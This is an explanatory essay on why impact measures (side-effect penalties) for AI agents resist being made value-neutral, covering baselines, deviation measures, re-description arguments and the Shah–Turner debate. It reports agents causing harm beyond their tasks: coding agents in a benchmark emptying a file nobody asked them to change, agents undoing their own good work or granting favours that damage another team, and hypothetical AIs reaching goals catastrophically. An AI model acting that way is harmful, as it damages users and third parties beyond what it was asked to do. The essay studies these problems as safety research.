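# Why value-neutral impact measures are hard to build: the degrees-of-freedom problem in side-effect penalties for AI agents

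## What a side-effect penalty is and why designers wanted a neutral one

A side-effect penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward so that the agent does its task without changing the rest of the world more than the task requires. AI safety researchers have worked on these penalties, also called impact regularisers, since the mid-2010s. An impact measure is the rule that turns a change in the world into a number. Many of these researchers wanted an impact measure that a machine could compute without any information about what people value.

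*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example. A designer wants a robot to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going round takes longer. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase. But the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and anyone who tries to list every such accident in advance is likely to miss some. A reward that covers one aspect of a large environment gives everything else a value of zero, so the agent will accept major damage elsewhere for a tiny gain on the task.

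A side effect is a change the agent makes that its task did not require. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room, when it could have crossed without breaking it. Breaking eggs to make an omelette is not a side effect, because the task requires it.

Software agents also cause harmful side effects. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on harmless-looking requests. One request was for a script that would append one file to another and be safe to run twice. The agent met this request by emptying the source file, which nobody had asked it to change. On average, frontier agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the harm that the test looked for. The gap overstates the everyday risk because Chen and colleagues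 reworded ordinary tasks until some agent both succeeded and did harm, then kept the best 150 of 1,046 cases. Each task has its own test for harm, because which changes count as harmful depends on the task. A general impact measure would make these separate tests unnecessary.

### The formula

Nearly all of this work takes place in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by collecting reward. A state describes the world at a given moment, including where the robot and the box are and whether the vase is whole. When the agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function assigns a number to what happened. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and training searches for the policy that collects the most reward over time.

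Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that covers most proposals:

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_t, b_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, and $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the task reward the designer wrote down. The baseline $b_t$ is the state we compare $s_t$ with, and the deviation measure $d$ gives the distance between them as a single number. The scale $\lambda \ge 0$ is the number of points subtracted from the task reward for each unit of deviation.

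Suppose the robot earns 50 points for reaching the far side of the room and loses 1 point per step. The straight path takes 5 steps and breaks the vase, for a score of 45. The detour takes 7 steps and scores 43, so without a penalty the robot breaks the vase. Now let $d$ be 1 if something is broken and 0 otherwise. The straight path then scores $45 - \lambda$, and the detour scores higher once $\lambda$ exceeds 2. Making an omelette worth 50 points means breaking eggs, but the robot still makes it as long as $\lambda$ is below 50. Any $\lambda$ between 2 and 50 therefore produces both behaviours people want. Krakovna and colleagues rely on this kind of balance to separate intended effects from side effects.

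Nobody knows the right range beforehand. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) suggests reading $\lambda$ loosely as the designer's belief about how badly the task reward might be wrong, but this doesn't tell the designer what value to use. The usual procedure is to start with a $\lambda$ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) considers this unsafe, because the agent might do nothing through a million small reductions and then, at the next one, skip the safe range and behave dangerously. Armstrong and Levinstein also doubted that a safe range always exists, since the mere news that a powerful AI had done something could have large effects. Turner and colleagues found that lowering $\lambda$ step by step seemed to work in their experiments,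 but these took place in gridworlds, small simulated environments where a bad guess does no harm.

### Three baselines

Researchers mostly choose among three baselines, and each has a known fault.

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. A penalty measured against this baseline includes changes the agent did not cause, so the agent can lower its penalty by stopping others from making them. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test worlds, the agent takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it.

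The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. Armstrong and Levinstein use a version in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. To give that event a real probability, they imagine the start signal running along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The penalty then depends on how far the likely futures with the signal differ from those without it. The inaction baseline can give an agent an incentive to undo its own good work. For example, an agent might earn a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt that would have smashed it, then put the vase back because the vase is broken in the baseline.

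The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, is the world as it would be if the agent did nothing from this step on. It penalizes each action once, when the agent takes it, so the agent has no reason to put the vase back. But cleaning up doesn't reduce the penalty either. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. Wind through the open door may knock over a vase, and this baseline penalizes the agent for that when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door.

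Both inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is safe. Lindner and colleagues point out that this is false for an agent driving a car on a motorway. The available baselines have changed little since then. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) considers the same three options and chooses stepwise inaction.

Choosing a baseline takes human judgement, because telling good clean-up from bad requires some idea of what the task was for. But once a designer has chosen a baseline and defined "doing nothing", a good enough simulator could compute it without any information about what humans want. The deviation measure is harder to make neutral.

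### What the deviation measure has to decide

$d$ has to reduce the whole difference between two states of the world to one number. In the made-up room, $d$ counted only breakages, which was a choice. Suppose it also counted every carpet tile the robot scuffs, with the same weight as a broken vase. Then $d$ is 6 for the straight path (five tiles and a vase) and 7 for the detour. The scores are $45 - 6\lambda$ and $43 - 7\lambda$, so the robot breaks the vase whatever the value of $\lambda$, and raising $\lambda$ only widens the gap. The penalty works as written, but it counts the wrong things or gives them the wrong weights.

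Lindner and colleagues make the same point with a chemical plant. An AI system runs the plant for maximum output, under a penalty that grows with the mass of waste released, whether the waste is toxic or harmless. The system may therefore choose a reaction that yields a small amount of poison over one that yields a larger amount of oxygen. A high $\lambda$ makes the system shut down the plant, while a lower one leaves the risk of poison in place.

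A designer can set the weights by formula instead of by hand, but choosing the formula is still a choice about how much each side effect matters. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains agents to change chosen variables and penalises changes in all the others, measured from the starting state. Each variable's weight is $\lambda$ divided by the largest distance between any two of its values, so no single variable can add more than $\lambda$ to the penalty. This formula uses no information about people, and it penalises opening a door as much as smashing a vase if the door can only be open or closed and the vase only whole or broken.

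### What "value-neutral" means

An impact measure is value-neutral if a machine can compute it without information about what humans care about. According to the article *value laden*, a quantity is value-laden "when it passes through human goals and desires", so that an agent could not reliably work it out without a lot of complicated information about those goals. The article's example is a cancer drug. If the drug raises a patient's thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5%, that probably matters little, but if it raises serotonin by 5% and the patient's mood changes markedly, most people would call that important. A perfect knowledge of biology would predict both changes but not show which one people mind.

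Alexander Turner, first author on *Conservative Agency*, included neutrality in a 2018 list of requirements for impact measures and quoted this definition there. The share of originally reachable states that the agent can still reach would meet the neutrality requirement, but a neural network that takes two states and returns the amount of "bad change" between them would not.

His main reason was that designers want a side-effect penalty in case their attempt to teach an AI human values goes wrong. If the penalty relies on the same teaching, it fails at the same time, and the designers have one safeguard where they thought they had two. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the post in which he later proposed his own measure, describes the hope that even an unaligned agent would do small bad things instead of big ones. He added that a value-based measure good enough to trust would make a penalty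 largely unnecessary, because an agent that simply minimised badness according to that measure would already be aligned.

The argument about shared failure is a good reason not to rely heavily on learned values, but a weaker reason to avoid them entirely. Turner accepted that a measure could make some use of a roughly correct model of human preferences, though it would then be at least as wrong as that model. Whether that error is tolerable depends on how much information about preferences the measure uses and how it gets that information, and the argument does not settle either question.

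Designers also hoped that a neutral penalty would be easier to specify. Armstrong and Levinstein start from goals such as "cure this person's cancer", which a powerful AI could satisfy by killing the patient. A designer can add "and don't kill anyone", then "and don't imprison people", but the list has to grow with the AI's power. Low impact was meant to replace the list. *low impact* suggests that "have fewer side effects" might have a simple core that an AI could learn with a manageable amount of training, whereas "have no bad side effects" does not. *value laden* compares this to how a library of every possible book takes less information to describe than a library holding one particular book. In the same way, "any impact" might be easier to specify than "impact that people mind", even though it covers more. Victoria Krakovna, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), called the research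 a pursuit of "minimalistic value alignment", since a general heuristic like low impact may be easier to capture than everything humans want.

Even a neutral measure relies partly on human values through its baseline. There is no general reason to leave things as they are, and in a world that suited nobody, a side-effect penalty would protect nothing in particular. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be harmful on average because the status quo may already reflect human preferences. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) explain that a world without the agent carries information about what people want because people have improved it, continue to improve it, and evolved to suit it, for example by breathing the oxygen in its air. The baseline therefore gives a reason to avoid change in general, but no weights for comparing one change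 with another, which the robot in the room needs to choose between a vase and seven carpet tiles.

In July 2020, Turner added a note that he no longer endorsed the list as a way of grading impact measures, and he referred readers to a later series, "Reframing Impact". His index of posts on *impact regularization* dates the series' conclusion to February 2020. He did not address the argument about shared failure in the note.

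### A short chronology

Armstrong and Levinstein's paper is dated 2015, but they didn't post it publicly until May 2017. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) made side effects one of five research problems for machine learning in general. In June 2018 Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which measures how many states an agent can no longer reach. Turner published his list of requirements later that year, and Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that he doubted a neutral measure could be both safe and useful. Turner also proposed his own measure that year, attainable utility preservation, which tracks changes in how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) describes existing impact measures as limited to fairly simple environments such as gridworlds, partly because they need to observe the full state of the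 world. Some researchers still want a neutral measure. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes measuring what people are able to do instead of what the agent is able to do. Its working hypothesis is that an approach with no information about anyone's goals could make AI systems useful as well as safe.

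## The case that the world offers too many things to measure

The simplest way to keep an impact measure neutral is to count every change equally, so that nobody has to decide which changes matter. This fails because almost any action an agent takes changes many things around it. A robot that crosses a room pushes the air aside, warms it with its motors and delays whoever was waiting to use the doorway. Most of these changes don't matter to anyone, so they make up most of the total.

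### Air molecules and the vase

A cubic metre of air at room temperature contains about $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ molecules, so a room of 40 cubic metres contains about $10^{27}$. Suppose the deviation measure $d$ adds 1 for each molecule that isn't where it would have been if the robot had stood still, and 1 for a broken vase. Each molecule collides with others billions of times a second, and the collisions magnify small differences, so soon after the robot's first step practically every molecule is in a different place. So $d$ is about $10^{27}$ if the robot takes the detour and $10^{27} + 1$ if it goes straight through the vase.

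Before any penalty, the robot in the earlier example scored 45 for the straight path and 43 for the detour. It scores nothing for standing still, so it will take the detour only if

$$43 - 10^{27}\lambda > 0$$

which requires a $\lambda$ below $4.3 \times 10^{-26}$. With a $\lambda$ that small, breaking the vase adds less than $10^{-25}$ points to the penalty and saves the robot 2 points of walking. A $\lambda$ above 2 would protect the vase, but it would also put a penalty of more than $10^{27}$ points on taking a single step. No value of $\lambda$ produces a robot that crosses the room and leaves the vase whole.

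If the measure counts the vase atom by atom, the vase and its water contribute roughly $10^{26}$ atoms, which is no longer negligible compared with the air, so some $\lambda$ might now make the robot go around the vase. But sliding the vase a metre to the left moves about as many atoms as smashing it, so the measure penalises both equally.

The article *low impact* describes a more general version of the failure. Even a twitch of the thumb sends out gravitational ripples that will eventually nudge atoms on the other side of the galaxy. If $d$ counts the particles an action affects at all, every action gets the maximum penalty. Subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change which action scores best, so the agent behaves as if it had no penalty. This might not show up in testing, because an AI with a crude model of the world would predict that its actions affect only a few things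 and would keep that number small. If it later learned more physics, it would find that every action affects everything, and the penalty would stop working just as the AI became more capable.

A designer could instead add up how far each atom moves. This sum would distinguish an explosion from a footstep, but according to the article, it would drop to zero once the AI decided that the world contains quarks and no atoms. The designer would need a notion of distance that carries over to whatever physics the AI comes to believe. Even then, because every atom counts, an AI told to cure cancer with the least impact might lower its penalty by spreading across galaxies and holding everything outside human bodies close to the state it would otherwise have been in.

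In 2019, Daniel Filan, the AI safety researcher who hosts AXRP, made the physical argument in terms of phase space, where a single point fixes the position and momentum of every particle. For the air in a room, that takes about $6 \times 10^{27}$ numbers, six for each molecule. The history of the world is a path through this space, and Filan argued that switching on any computer that does important work will change the path a great deal. The computer's heat moves air molecules, which changes the later weather. People who wait for a program to finish do things at different times, so they meet different people and have different children. Filan found it hard to see how an impact measure could work unless it described the world in nearly the same terms people use to judge how good a world is.

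Victoria Krakovna made a similar argument the same year, and put it first in a list of concerns about impact measures. She wrote that in the real world, "irrelevant factors" such as heat dissipation, convection currents and the positions of air molecules are likely to dominate a measure. She extended this to measures of what an agent is able to do. If a designer picks the agent's possible goals at random, most of them will be to arrange air molecules in particular ways, and a measure of how well the agent could pursue such goals will depend little on what happens to vases.

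The problem remains even if a measure ignores small things. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) repeats an argument about a measure that covers only large objects such as mountains and planets. An AI works out that its actions have pushed the Earth very slightly off balance, and that this will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If the measure counts displaced mass, killing every human being adds almost nothing to the total, because all living people together have a mass of about $4 \times 10^{11}$ kg, less than one part in ten trillion of the Earth's mass of about $6 \times 10^{24}$ kg.

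### The same change in two descriptions

A designer can always replace one list of variables with another that describes exactly the same world, and the replacement can reverse which of two outcomes is farther from the baseline. There is no logical reason to treat one short list as the right one, and if there were, the physical argument would be much weaker.

A staircase light has one switch at the bottom and one at the top, and it is on whenever the switches are in different positions. At the start, both switches are down and the light is off. In outcome X both switches are up, in outcome Y only the bottom one is up, and in outcome Z only the top one is up. The positions of the two switches describe the staircase completely, and so do the position of one switch and the state of the light, because any two of these three facts determine the third. In the table, 1 means "up" or "on", and the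 last four columns count how many facts have changed since the start.

| Outcome | Bottom switch | Top switch | Light | Both switches | Bottom switch and light | Top switch and light | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose a staircase light has a switch at the top and another at the bottom, and flipping either one turns the light on or off. Change X flips both switches, which leaves the light as it was, while Y flips only the bottom switch and Z flips only the top one. If the measure counts the two switches, X is a bigger change than Y. If it counts the bottom switch and the light, Y is bigger than X, and if it counts the top switch and the light, Z is the biggest, although the staircase is the same in each case. Someone trying to sleep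 on the landing would mind Y more than X, and someone worried about wear on the switches would mind X more, but the wiring gives no reason to prefer either ranking.

Philosophers ran into this difficulty when they tried to measure how close a false theory is to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an example that David Miller published in 1974. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. The theory that it is cold, rainy and windy contains one mistake, and the theory that it is cold, dry and still contains three. Now call the weather "Minnesotan" if it is hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is hot and windy or cold and still. When the theories are restated in terms of hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan, the first contains three mistakes and the second only one.

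Logic gives no reason to prefer the ordinary weather words to "Minnesotan", even if "Minnesotan" seems artificial, because each vocabulary can be defined in terms of the other. For example, the weather is rainy exactly when it is either hot and Minnesotan or cold and not Minnesotan. The encyclopedia discusses two replies that this point does not defeat. One is from Pavel Tichý, who denied that sentences in the two vocabularies express the same propositions. Whether or not his reply helps theories of truth, it does not help the designer of a robot, because the staircase ends up in the same state whichever words the designer uses.

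The other reply is that some words "carve reality at the joints" and others don't. On the philosopher David Armstrong's version, developed science tells us which words do, and our best guess is the terms of fundamental physics, such as "electron" and "mass". For an impact measure, this brings back the problem of the air molecules. Physics is the most promising neutral source of a privileged vocabulary, but in its terms breaking a vase is a minor rearrangement of particles.

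### Counting every possible variable

A designer might count the variables from all the descriptions instead of choosing between them. On the staircase, every outcome then has exactly two changes (last column of the table), so the measure scores them all the same.

Satosi Watanabe proved a general result of this kind and called it the theorem of the ugly duckling. If any selection of objects counts as a class, including none and all, then four objects form $2^4 = 16$ classes, because each object is either in a class or out of it. Any two of the objects share $2^2 = 4$ of these classes, because each of the other two can still be in or out. With $n$ objects, any two share $2^{n-2}$ classes. If similarity means the number of classes two things share, an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

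The staircase has four possible states, so the theorem applies to it directly. Each of the 16 classes of states corresponds to a yes/no question. For example, the class containing X and Y corresponds to "is the bottom switch up?" For any two states, 4 questions have the answer yes in both, 4 have the answer no in both, and 8 have different answers. A measure that counted every question equally would therefore give the same distance, 8, for any change. The quark problem also makes the penalty equal for everything the agent might do, but here the result follows from counting alone and doesn't depend on physics.

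In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson looks for a solution to this problem. Blumson points out that it arises even with finitely many properties, though many philosophers treat it as a puzzle about infinity because any two things have infinitely many properties in common. One option is to use a general rule to limit which properties count. David Armstrong's rule, for instance, admits properties joined by "and" but none built with "or" or "not". Blumson argues that under this rule each thing has at most one property, so no two different things resemble each other at all.

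Blumson's own answer is to keep all the properties and weight them by how natural or important they are. But a neutral measure was supposed to work without information about importance. Naturalness might be neutral, but someone would have to explain why an intact vase is more natural to track than a particular arrangement of air, without mentioning that people care about vases.

### Variables, units and weights

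A measure that compares two states variable by variable usually has something like this form:

$$d(s_t, b_t) = \sum_i w_i \, \frac{|\phi_i(s_t) - \phi_i(b_t)|}{u_i}$$

Each $\phi_i$ is a variable the designer chooses to track, such as the temperature of the room. The unit $u_i$ is the size of change in that variable that counts as one, and the weight $w_i$ is the amount each unit adds to the penalty. The designer has to choose all three, even if only by accepting the software's defaults.

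Amodei and colleagues illustrate the choice of variables with a spinning fan. The fan changes constantly if the variables include the angle of its blades, but stays the same if they include only whether it is running. The choice of variables can affect what an agent does. Suppose the baseline is the starting state, with the fan running. An agent whose variables include the blade angle but not the switch can bring its penalty to zero by stopping the fan with the blades in their starting position. An agent whose only variable is whether the fan is running gets a penalty for stopping it and none for leaving it alone.

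When a measure compares different kinds of change, its result can depend on the units. Suppose a robot can do its job either by moving a chair half a metre or by warming the room by 1 °C, and it picks the change with the smaller number. In metres and degrees the changes are 0.5 and 1, so it moves the chair. In centimetres and degrees they are 50 and 1, so it warms the room. *Focused Skill Discovery* avoids this by dividing each change by the largest one that variable could undergo, but the designer still has to judge how large that is. If the chair can move at most 5 metres, moving it half a metre counts as 0.1. If the designer assumes an ordinary temperature range of 5 °C, warming the room counts as 0.2, so the robot moves the chair. If the range allows for a fire and runs to 500 °C, warming the room counts as 0.002, so the robot does that instead.

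Naiff and Goel consider a measure that uses only the largest single change instead of the sum. This stops $10^{27}$ tiny changes from adding up, but the measure depends just as much on units, since they determine which change is largest. The total also needs a unit. Lindner and colleagues note that $\lambda$ generally has to both make the penalty comparable with the task reward and set how cautious the agent is.

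In the formula, only the ratio $w_i / u_i$ affects the result, so a designer who picks units without much thought has picked weights as well. It still helps to consider the two separately, because sensible units don't guarantee good weights. The penalty for the chemical plant used kilograms, a sensible unit, but gave poison and oxygen the same weight. Weights also have a sign. Lindner and colleagues imagine that the plant finds a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost. People would want this, but a measure that counts only the size of each change would penalise it. On AXRP, Krakovna said that human preferences could enter an impact measure through the way it represents the world, through its weights, or through both.

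AI safety researchers have used the phrase "degrees of freedom" for this problem in two senses. In *Humean degree of freedom* (March 2016 at the latest), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applies it to any concept whose meaning depends on what someone prefers, such as "important impact on the world". The name refers to David Hume, the philosopher who argued that facts alone never settle what anyone ought to do. Linda Linsefors used the phrase for the many ways the world can vary. In *Optimization Regularization through Time Penalty* (dated 1 January 2019 in a list of posts on *mild optimization*), Linsefors called a value-neutral impact measure almost impossible because the world has too many degrees of freedom. The two senses are connected because an impact measure needs a weight for each way the world can vary, and facts alone do not determine the weights.

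### How much the argument proves

The staircase example generalises. If $n$ yes/no facts describe a world completely, it has $2^n$ possible states, and any one-to-one relabelling of those states is an equally complete description. With two or more facts, a designer can take any two outcomes that differ from the baseline and find a description that puts either one farther from the baseline than the other. The facts alone therefore don't determine how to rank changes by size, and every deviation measure depends partly on its designer's choices.

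One requirement on Turner's 2018 list is that a measure should give roughly the same result however the agent represents the world. A measure that counts changed variables cannot meet this requirement, because the count depends on which variables the agent uses. Turner thought counting separate effects was the wrong approach, and looked for a measure that would not depend on what the agent thinks the world is made of.

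The argument does not show that the designer must put in a model of human values. The orbit example, from which Naiff and Goel conclude that any measure of impact has to specify what is relevant to humans, rules out only displaced mass and measures like it. The re-description argument shows that no description is privileged, but a designer needs only one that works. The designer might choose it on grounds other than values, such as how much it helps to predict. The temperature of a room helps to predict many other things, while the position of a single molecule predicts almost nothing for long, and that difference does not depend on what people want.

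Human perception is another possible source. *Respects for Similarity*, a paper by psychologists, answers the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who had used the duckling argument to attack the whole idea of similarity. The paper accepts that similarity is flexible and that the attack could be very damaging, but argues that the process of comparing two things systematically fixes which respects count. If so, a designer could base part of the choice of what to measure on how people compare things. This would require information about people, but not necessarily about which outcomes they prefer.

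Even where values do have to come in, a little information may be enough. Take the earlier room with carpet tiles, where the straight path scuffs five and the detour seven, and let a broken vase count as much as $r$ scuffed tiles. The scores are

$$45 - (5 + r)\lambda \ \text{ for the straight path}, \qquad 43 - 7\lambda \ \text{ for the detour}.$$

The detour beats the straight path if $r > 2$ and $\lambda > 2/(r - 2)$, and it beats standing still if $\lambda < 43/7$, or about 6.1. Some $\lambda$ satisfies both conditions whenever $r$ is above roughly 2.33. Designers therefore need to know that the vase matters a good deal more than a tile, but not how much more. A designer who thinks a vase is worth three tiles can get the robot to walk round it, and so can one who thinks it is worth three million.

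Filan went further than the re-description argument, suggesting that finding the right description would probably take as much human input as teaching an AI human values directly, and that nobody would need an impact measure once that was done. Filan called this an impression rather than a belief. Krakovna also suspected that no measure could be both useful and fully neutral, but did not think neutrality was important in itself. She cared about whether designing an impact measure is easier than teaching an AI human values in general.

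It is clearly easier for the robot, because one rough comparison is enough. A more capable agent can make many more kinds of change, and each kind the designer has thought of needs at least a rough weight. Changes the designer has not thought of get whatever weight the formula happens to give them. The same difficulty led Armstrong and Levinstein to give up on lists of forbidden outcomes.

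## The case that no measure is neutral, safe and useful at once

Even if no description of the world is privileged, a designer might avoid choosing one by measuring how much a change matters to someone with goals. To stay neutral, the designer would include every possible goal. Stuart Armstrong, who had earlier proposed impact measures, came to think that this cannot work because every action ruins some possible goal. Rohin Shah claimed more broadly that any neutral measure will either allow some catastrophe or stop the AI from doing anything useful.

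### The yellow lamp

Armstrong imagined engineers who announce a low-impact AI that can only choose among four outputs. Three of the outputs light a green, a red or a blue lamp. The engineers can't remember whether the fourth lights a yellow lamp or starts a nuclear war.

Most people would call the AI low-impact if the output lights a lamp, but not if it starts a war. But a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, could give 100 points if no yellow lamp comes on in that room during that hour, and an astronomically negative score if one does. Under that function, lighting the lamp is a catastrophe and starting the war is low-impact. Armstrong agreed that this utility function is stupid, but it is possible, so an AI that had to be low-impact under every possible utility function would have to be low-impact under this one too.

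As with the yes/no questions about the staircase, counting every utility function equally makes all changes the same size. If there are three outcomes (nothing happens, the lamp lights, war starts) and each utility function scores each outcome 0 or 1, there are eight possible functions. Four score the lamp differently from nothing and four score war differently from nothing, so the average change is ½ and the largest change is 1 in both cases. If the designer removes the four functions that distinguish the lamp from nothing, the lamp's penalty falls to 0, while war still has an average of ½ and a maximum of 1. The penalty is now higher for war than for the lamp, but only because the designer decided that lamps don't matter.

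Armstrong and Levinstein had already made a selection of this kind. One of their proposed penalties, leaving out some conditions on background facts, is

$$R = \max_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \left| \mathbb{E}(u \mid X) - \mathbb{E}(u \mid \neg X) \right|$$

where $X$ means that the AI was switched on, $\neg X$ that it was not, and $\mathcal{U}$ is a set of utility functions. The penalty is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the expected score on any of them. In a footnote they suggest having a superintelligence pick a set that probably contains everything people might care about, and then adding other functions as a precaution. They also exclude functions that care directly about whether the AI is on, since these would make the penalty large whatever the AI did.

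The yellow-lamp argument assumes that impact means a change in scores and that every possible utility function counts. Turner rejected the first assumption. He wanted to measure how well an agent could still achieve each goal. An agent can still pursue almost any goal after a lamp has been on for an hour, but not after a nuclear war. The second assumption is also open to doubt. Shah thought that an AI with natural concepts would not take a hatred of yellow lamps seriously. A designer could try to get the same result by giving simpler functions more weight, but "no yellow lamp in this room" is already quite simple.

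Armstrong also concluded that the chosen set must capture something of human values. The argument doesn't prove this, because any rule that removes the lamp-haters would work, even one that didn't come from human values. Armstrong's main evidence was his own repeated failure to define low impact and similar ideas without human values. He warned that designers can make the choice without noticing, by building it into their model of the world. For example, if a simulated room contains a vase but no air currents, the agent can't protect the air currents instead of the vase.

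Well-meaning utility functions can cause trouble as well as silly ones. Armstrong described a benevolent but very impatient utility function, under which an AI that doesn't improve the world immediately is letting thousands of people die in agony. He still thought choosing a suitable set of utility functions would be easier than writing down human values in full.

### Shah's three requirements

In a comment on *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Shah wrote that it is hard for an impact measure to be objective (Shah's word for value-neutral), safe (it prevents every catastrophic plan) and useful (the AI can still do useful things) all at once. Turner's list of requirements had left out usefulness, and Shah used a deliberately bad penalty to show why this mattered.

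Suppose the best result is worth 1 point, and doing nothing is worth 0 points and carries no penalty. If every other action carries a penalty of 1.01, none of them can score more than −0.01, so the agent always does nothing. Shah noted that this penalty met every requirement on the list except being a "natural kind", meaning a natural concept and not an arbitrary rule. Turner replied that this requirement was on the list too. Shah answered that people can disagree about what is natural, whereas a penalty that always stops the agent is plainly bad.

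Shah said he believed the claim about the three requirements but had not proved it, and that his argument was not strong enough to convince everyone. He wanted anyone who proposed a measure to explain why the argument did not apply to that measure. Turner thought beliefs like this had held back earlier work, because it is hard to tell "it can't be done" from "I don't see how to do it".

By March 2019, Shah expected a strong tradeoff in which an impact measure that was both objective and safe would be much less useful. He described it in a newsletter passage that appears in *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, a discussion Turner opened that year. Turner later gave up his own list but called Shah's three requirements "about right".

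### Too much penalty, too little, and the range between

The tradeoff depends on the scale $\lambda$ and on how well the measure separates good plans from bad ones. Suppose an agent has to clear a fallen tree from a road. It can saw up the tree for 8 points or blast it, which is quicker, for 10. The measure gives sawing an impact of 2 and blasting an impact of 3.

| $\lambda$ | Do nothing | Saw | Blast | What the agent does |
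|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 7 | Blasts the tree |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Saws up the tree |
| 5 | 0 | −2 | −5 | Leaves the tree on the road |

Sawing scores highest only if $\lambda$ is between 2 and 4. Now suppose the measure also counts stirred-up air and delayed traffic, which add 2 to the impact of each method, bringing sawing to 4 and blasting to 5. Sawing still beats blasting only if $\lambda$ is above 2, but it now beats doing nothing only if $\lambda$ is below 2. So no $\lambda$ makes the agent saw up the tree, even though the measure still ranks the two methods correctly.

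This is why Krakovna, in *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, warned that irrelevant factors could make a safe agent less useful, because a penalty on high-impact actions would also fall on low-impact ones. Lindner and colleagues expect the same problem in chaotic environments, where even ordinary movements have large and unpredictable consequences. An agent there would either do nothing or have a penalty too weak to prevent side effects.

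A designer could leave unpredictable consequences out of the penalty, much as people don't hold each other responsible for them. Krakovna worried that an agent might then cause such consequences on purpose. The easiest remedy she saw was to limit how well the agent can model the effects of its actions, which would make it less useful. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent needs to predict consequences to avoid side effects at all.

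Searching for $\lambda$ also requires some sign that the agent has done harm. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) raise $\lambda$ after bad outcomes and lower it after good ones, so someone must first define what counts as bad.

Using information about harm in the penalty does not remove the tradeoff either. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes teams of language-model agents that ask one another for favours, some of which would damage the work of an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1% in cases designed as traps, but it also cut the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. Some useful cooperation disappeared even though the penalty targeted harm directly, which a neutral penalty would not do.

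### AlphaGo and recoverable losses

Shah's main example was AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. If people had valued human superiority at games very highly, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe, though its physical effects could have been much the same. A neutral measure depends only on those effects, so it would give AlphaGo about the same score in both cases. A penalty strong enough to stop the catastrophe would therefore also stop AlphaGo in the real world, where it was harmless.

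This is a good argument against a measure that has to be safe whatever people value. But designers only need one that is safe for the values people actually have, and Turner's reply relied on this difference. A low-impact agent could win at Go and still leave people able to beat it, if only by switching it off. A single defeat would be irrecoverable only for people whose goal was never to lose, and Turner thought human goals were not like that. He argued that real catastrophes destroy people's ability to achieve many different goals. Shah agreed that the example was extreme and that it was probably safe to assume people have no such goals.

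Another commenter suggested that people might have such a goal, which is never to cause an instance of extreme suffering, even in a computer simulation. Turner accepted that his measure did not address suffering inside an AI's own computations, and regarded that as a separate problem. He also doubted that anyone holds the goal so absolutely, since by that standard past suffering would already have partly and permanently ruined the universe.

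Turner's reply to the AlphaGo example implies that the measure is less neutral than it looks. The measure itself uses no information about people, but the case for its safety relies on a very general fact about human values, that people can live with losses they can recover from.

Turner also pointed out that his measure responds indirectly to human approval. An action that people dislike changes the chance that they will switch the agent off, and the measure counts that change. Shah answered that the more this effect keeps people safe, the less neutral the measure is.

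*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) comes closest to formalising Shah's claim. It models a designer who gives an agent a reward function that only approximates the designer's preferences, and it counts the bits of information about those preferences in the function. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause a catastrophe unless the number of bits is impractically large. Random behaviour is safe, because an agent needs competence to do great damage.

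Their result does not prove Shah's conjecture. The reward in their model depends only on the outcome, and the designer fixes it without knowing the environment. An inaction baseline depends on the agent's actual environment, so a penalty that uses one falls outside the model. They also prove that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount both averts catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. A neutral penalty might impose such a limit, but the designer would still have to find the right amount.

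### Turner's "choose two"

Turner once suggested, with low confidence, that a designer can have only two of three other things: large effects, no ontology, and few or no assumptions about values. An ontology here is a description, given to the agent in advance, of the kinds of things in the world. He could see how an agent might have small good effects without an ontology or any information about values. He could also see how an agent with an ontology might have large good effects and avoid catastrophe, even if its designer assumed little about human preferences.

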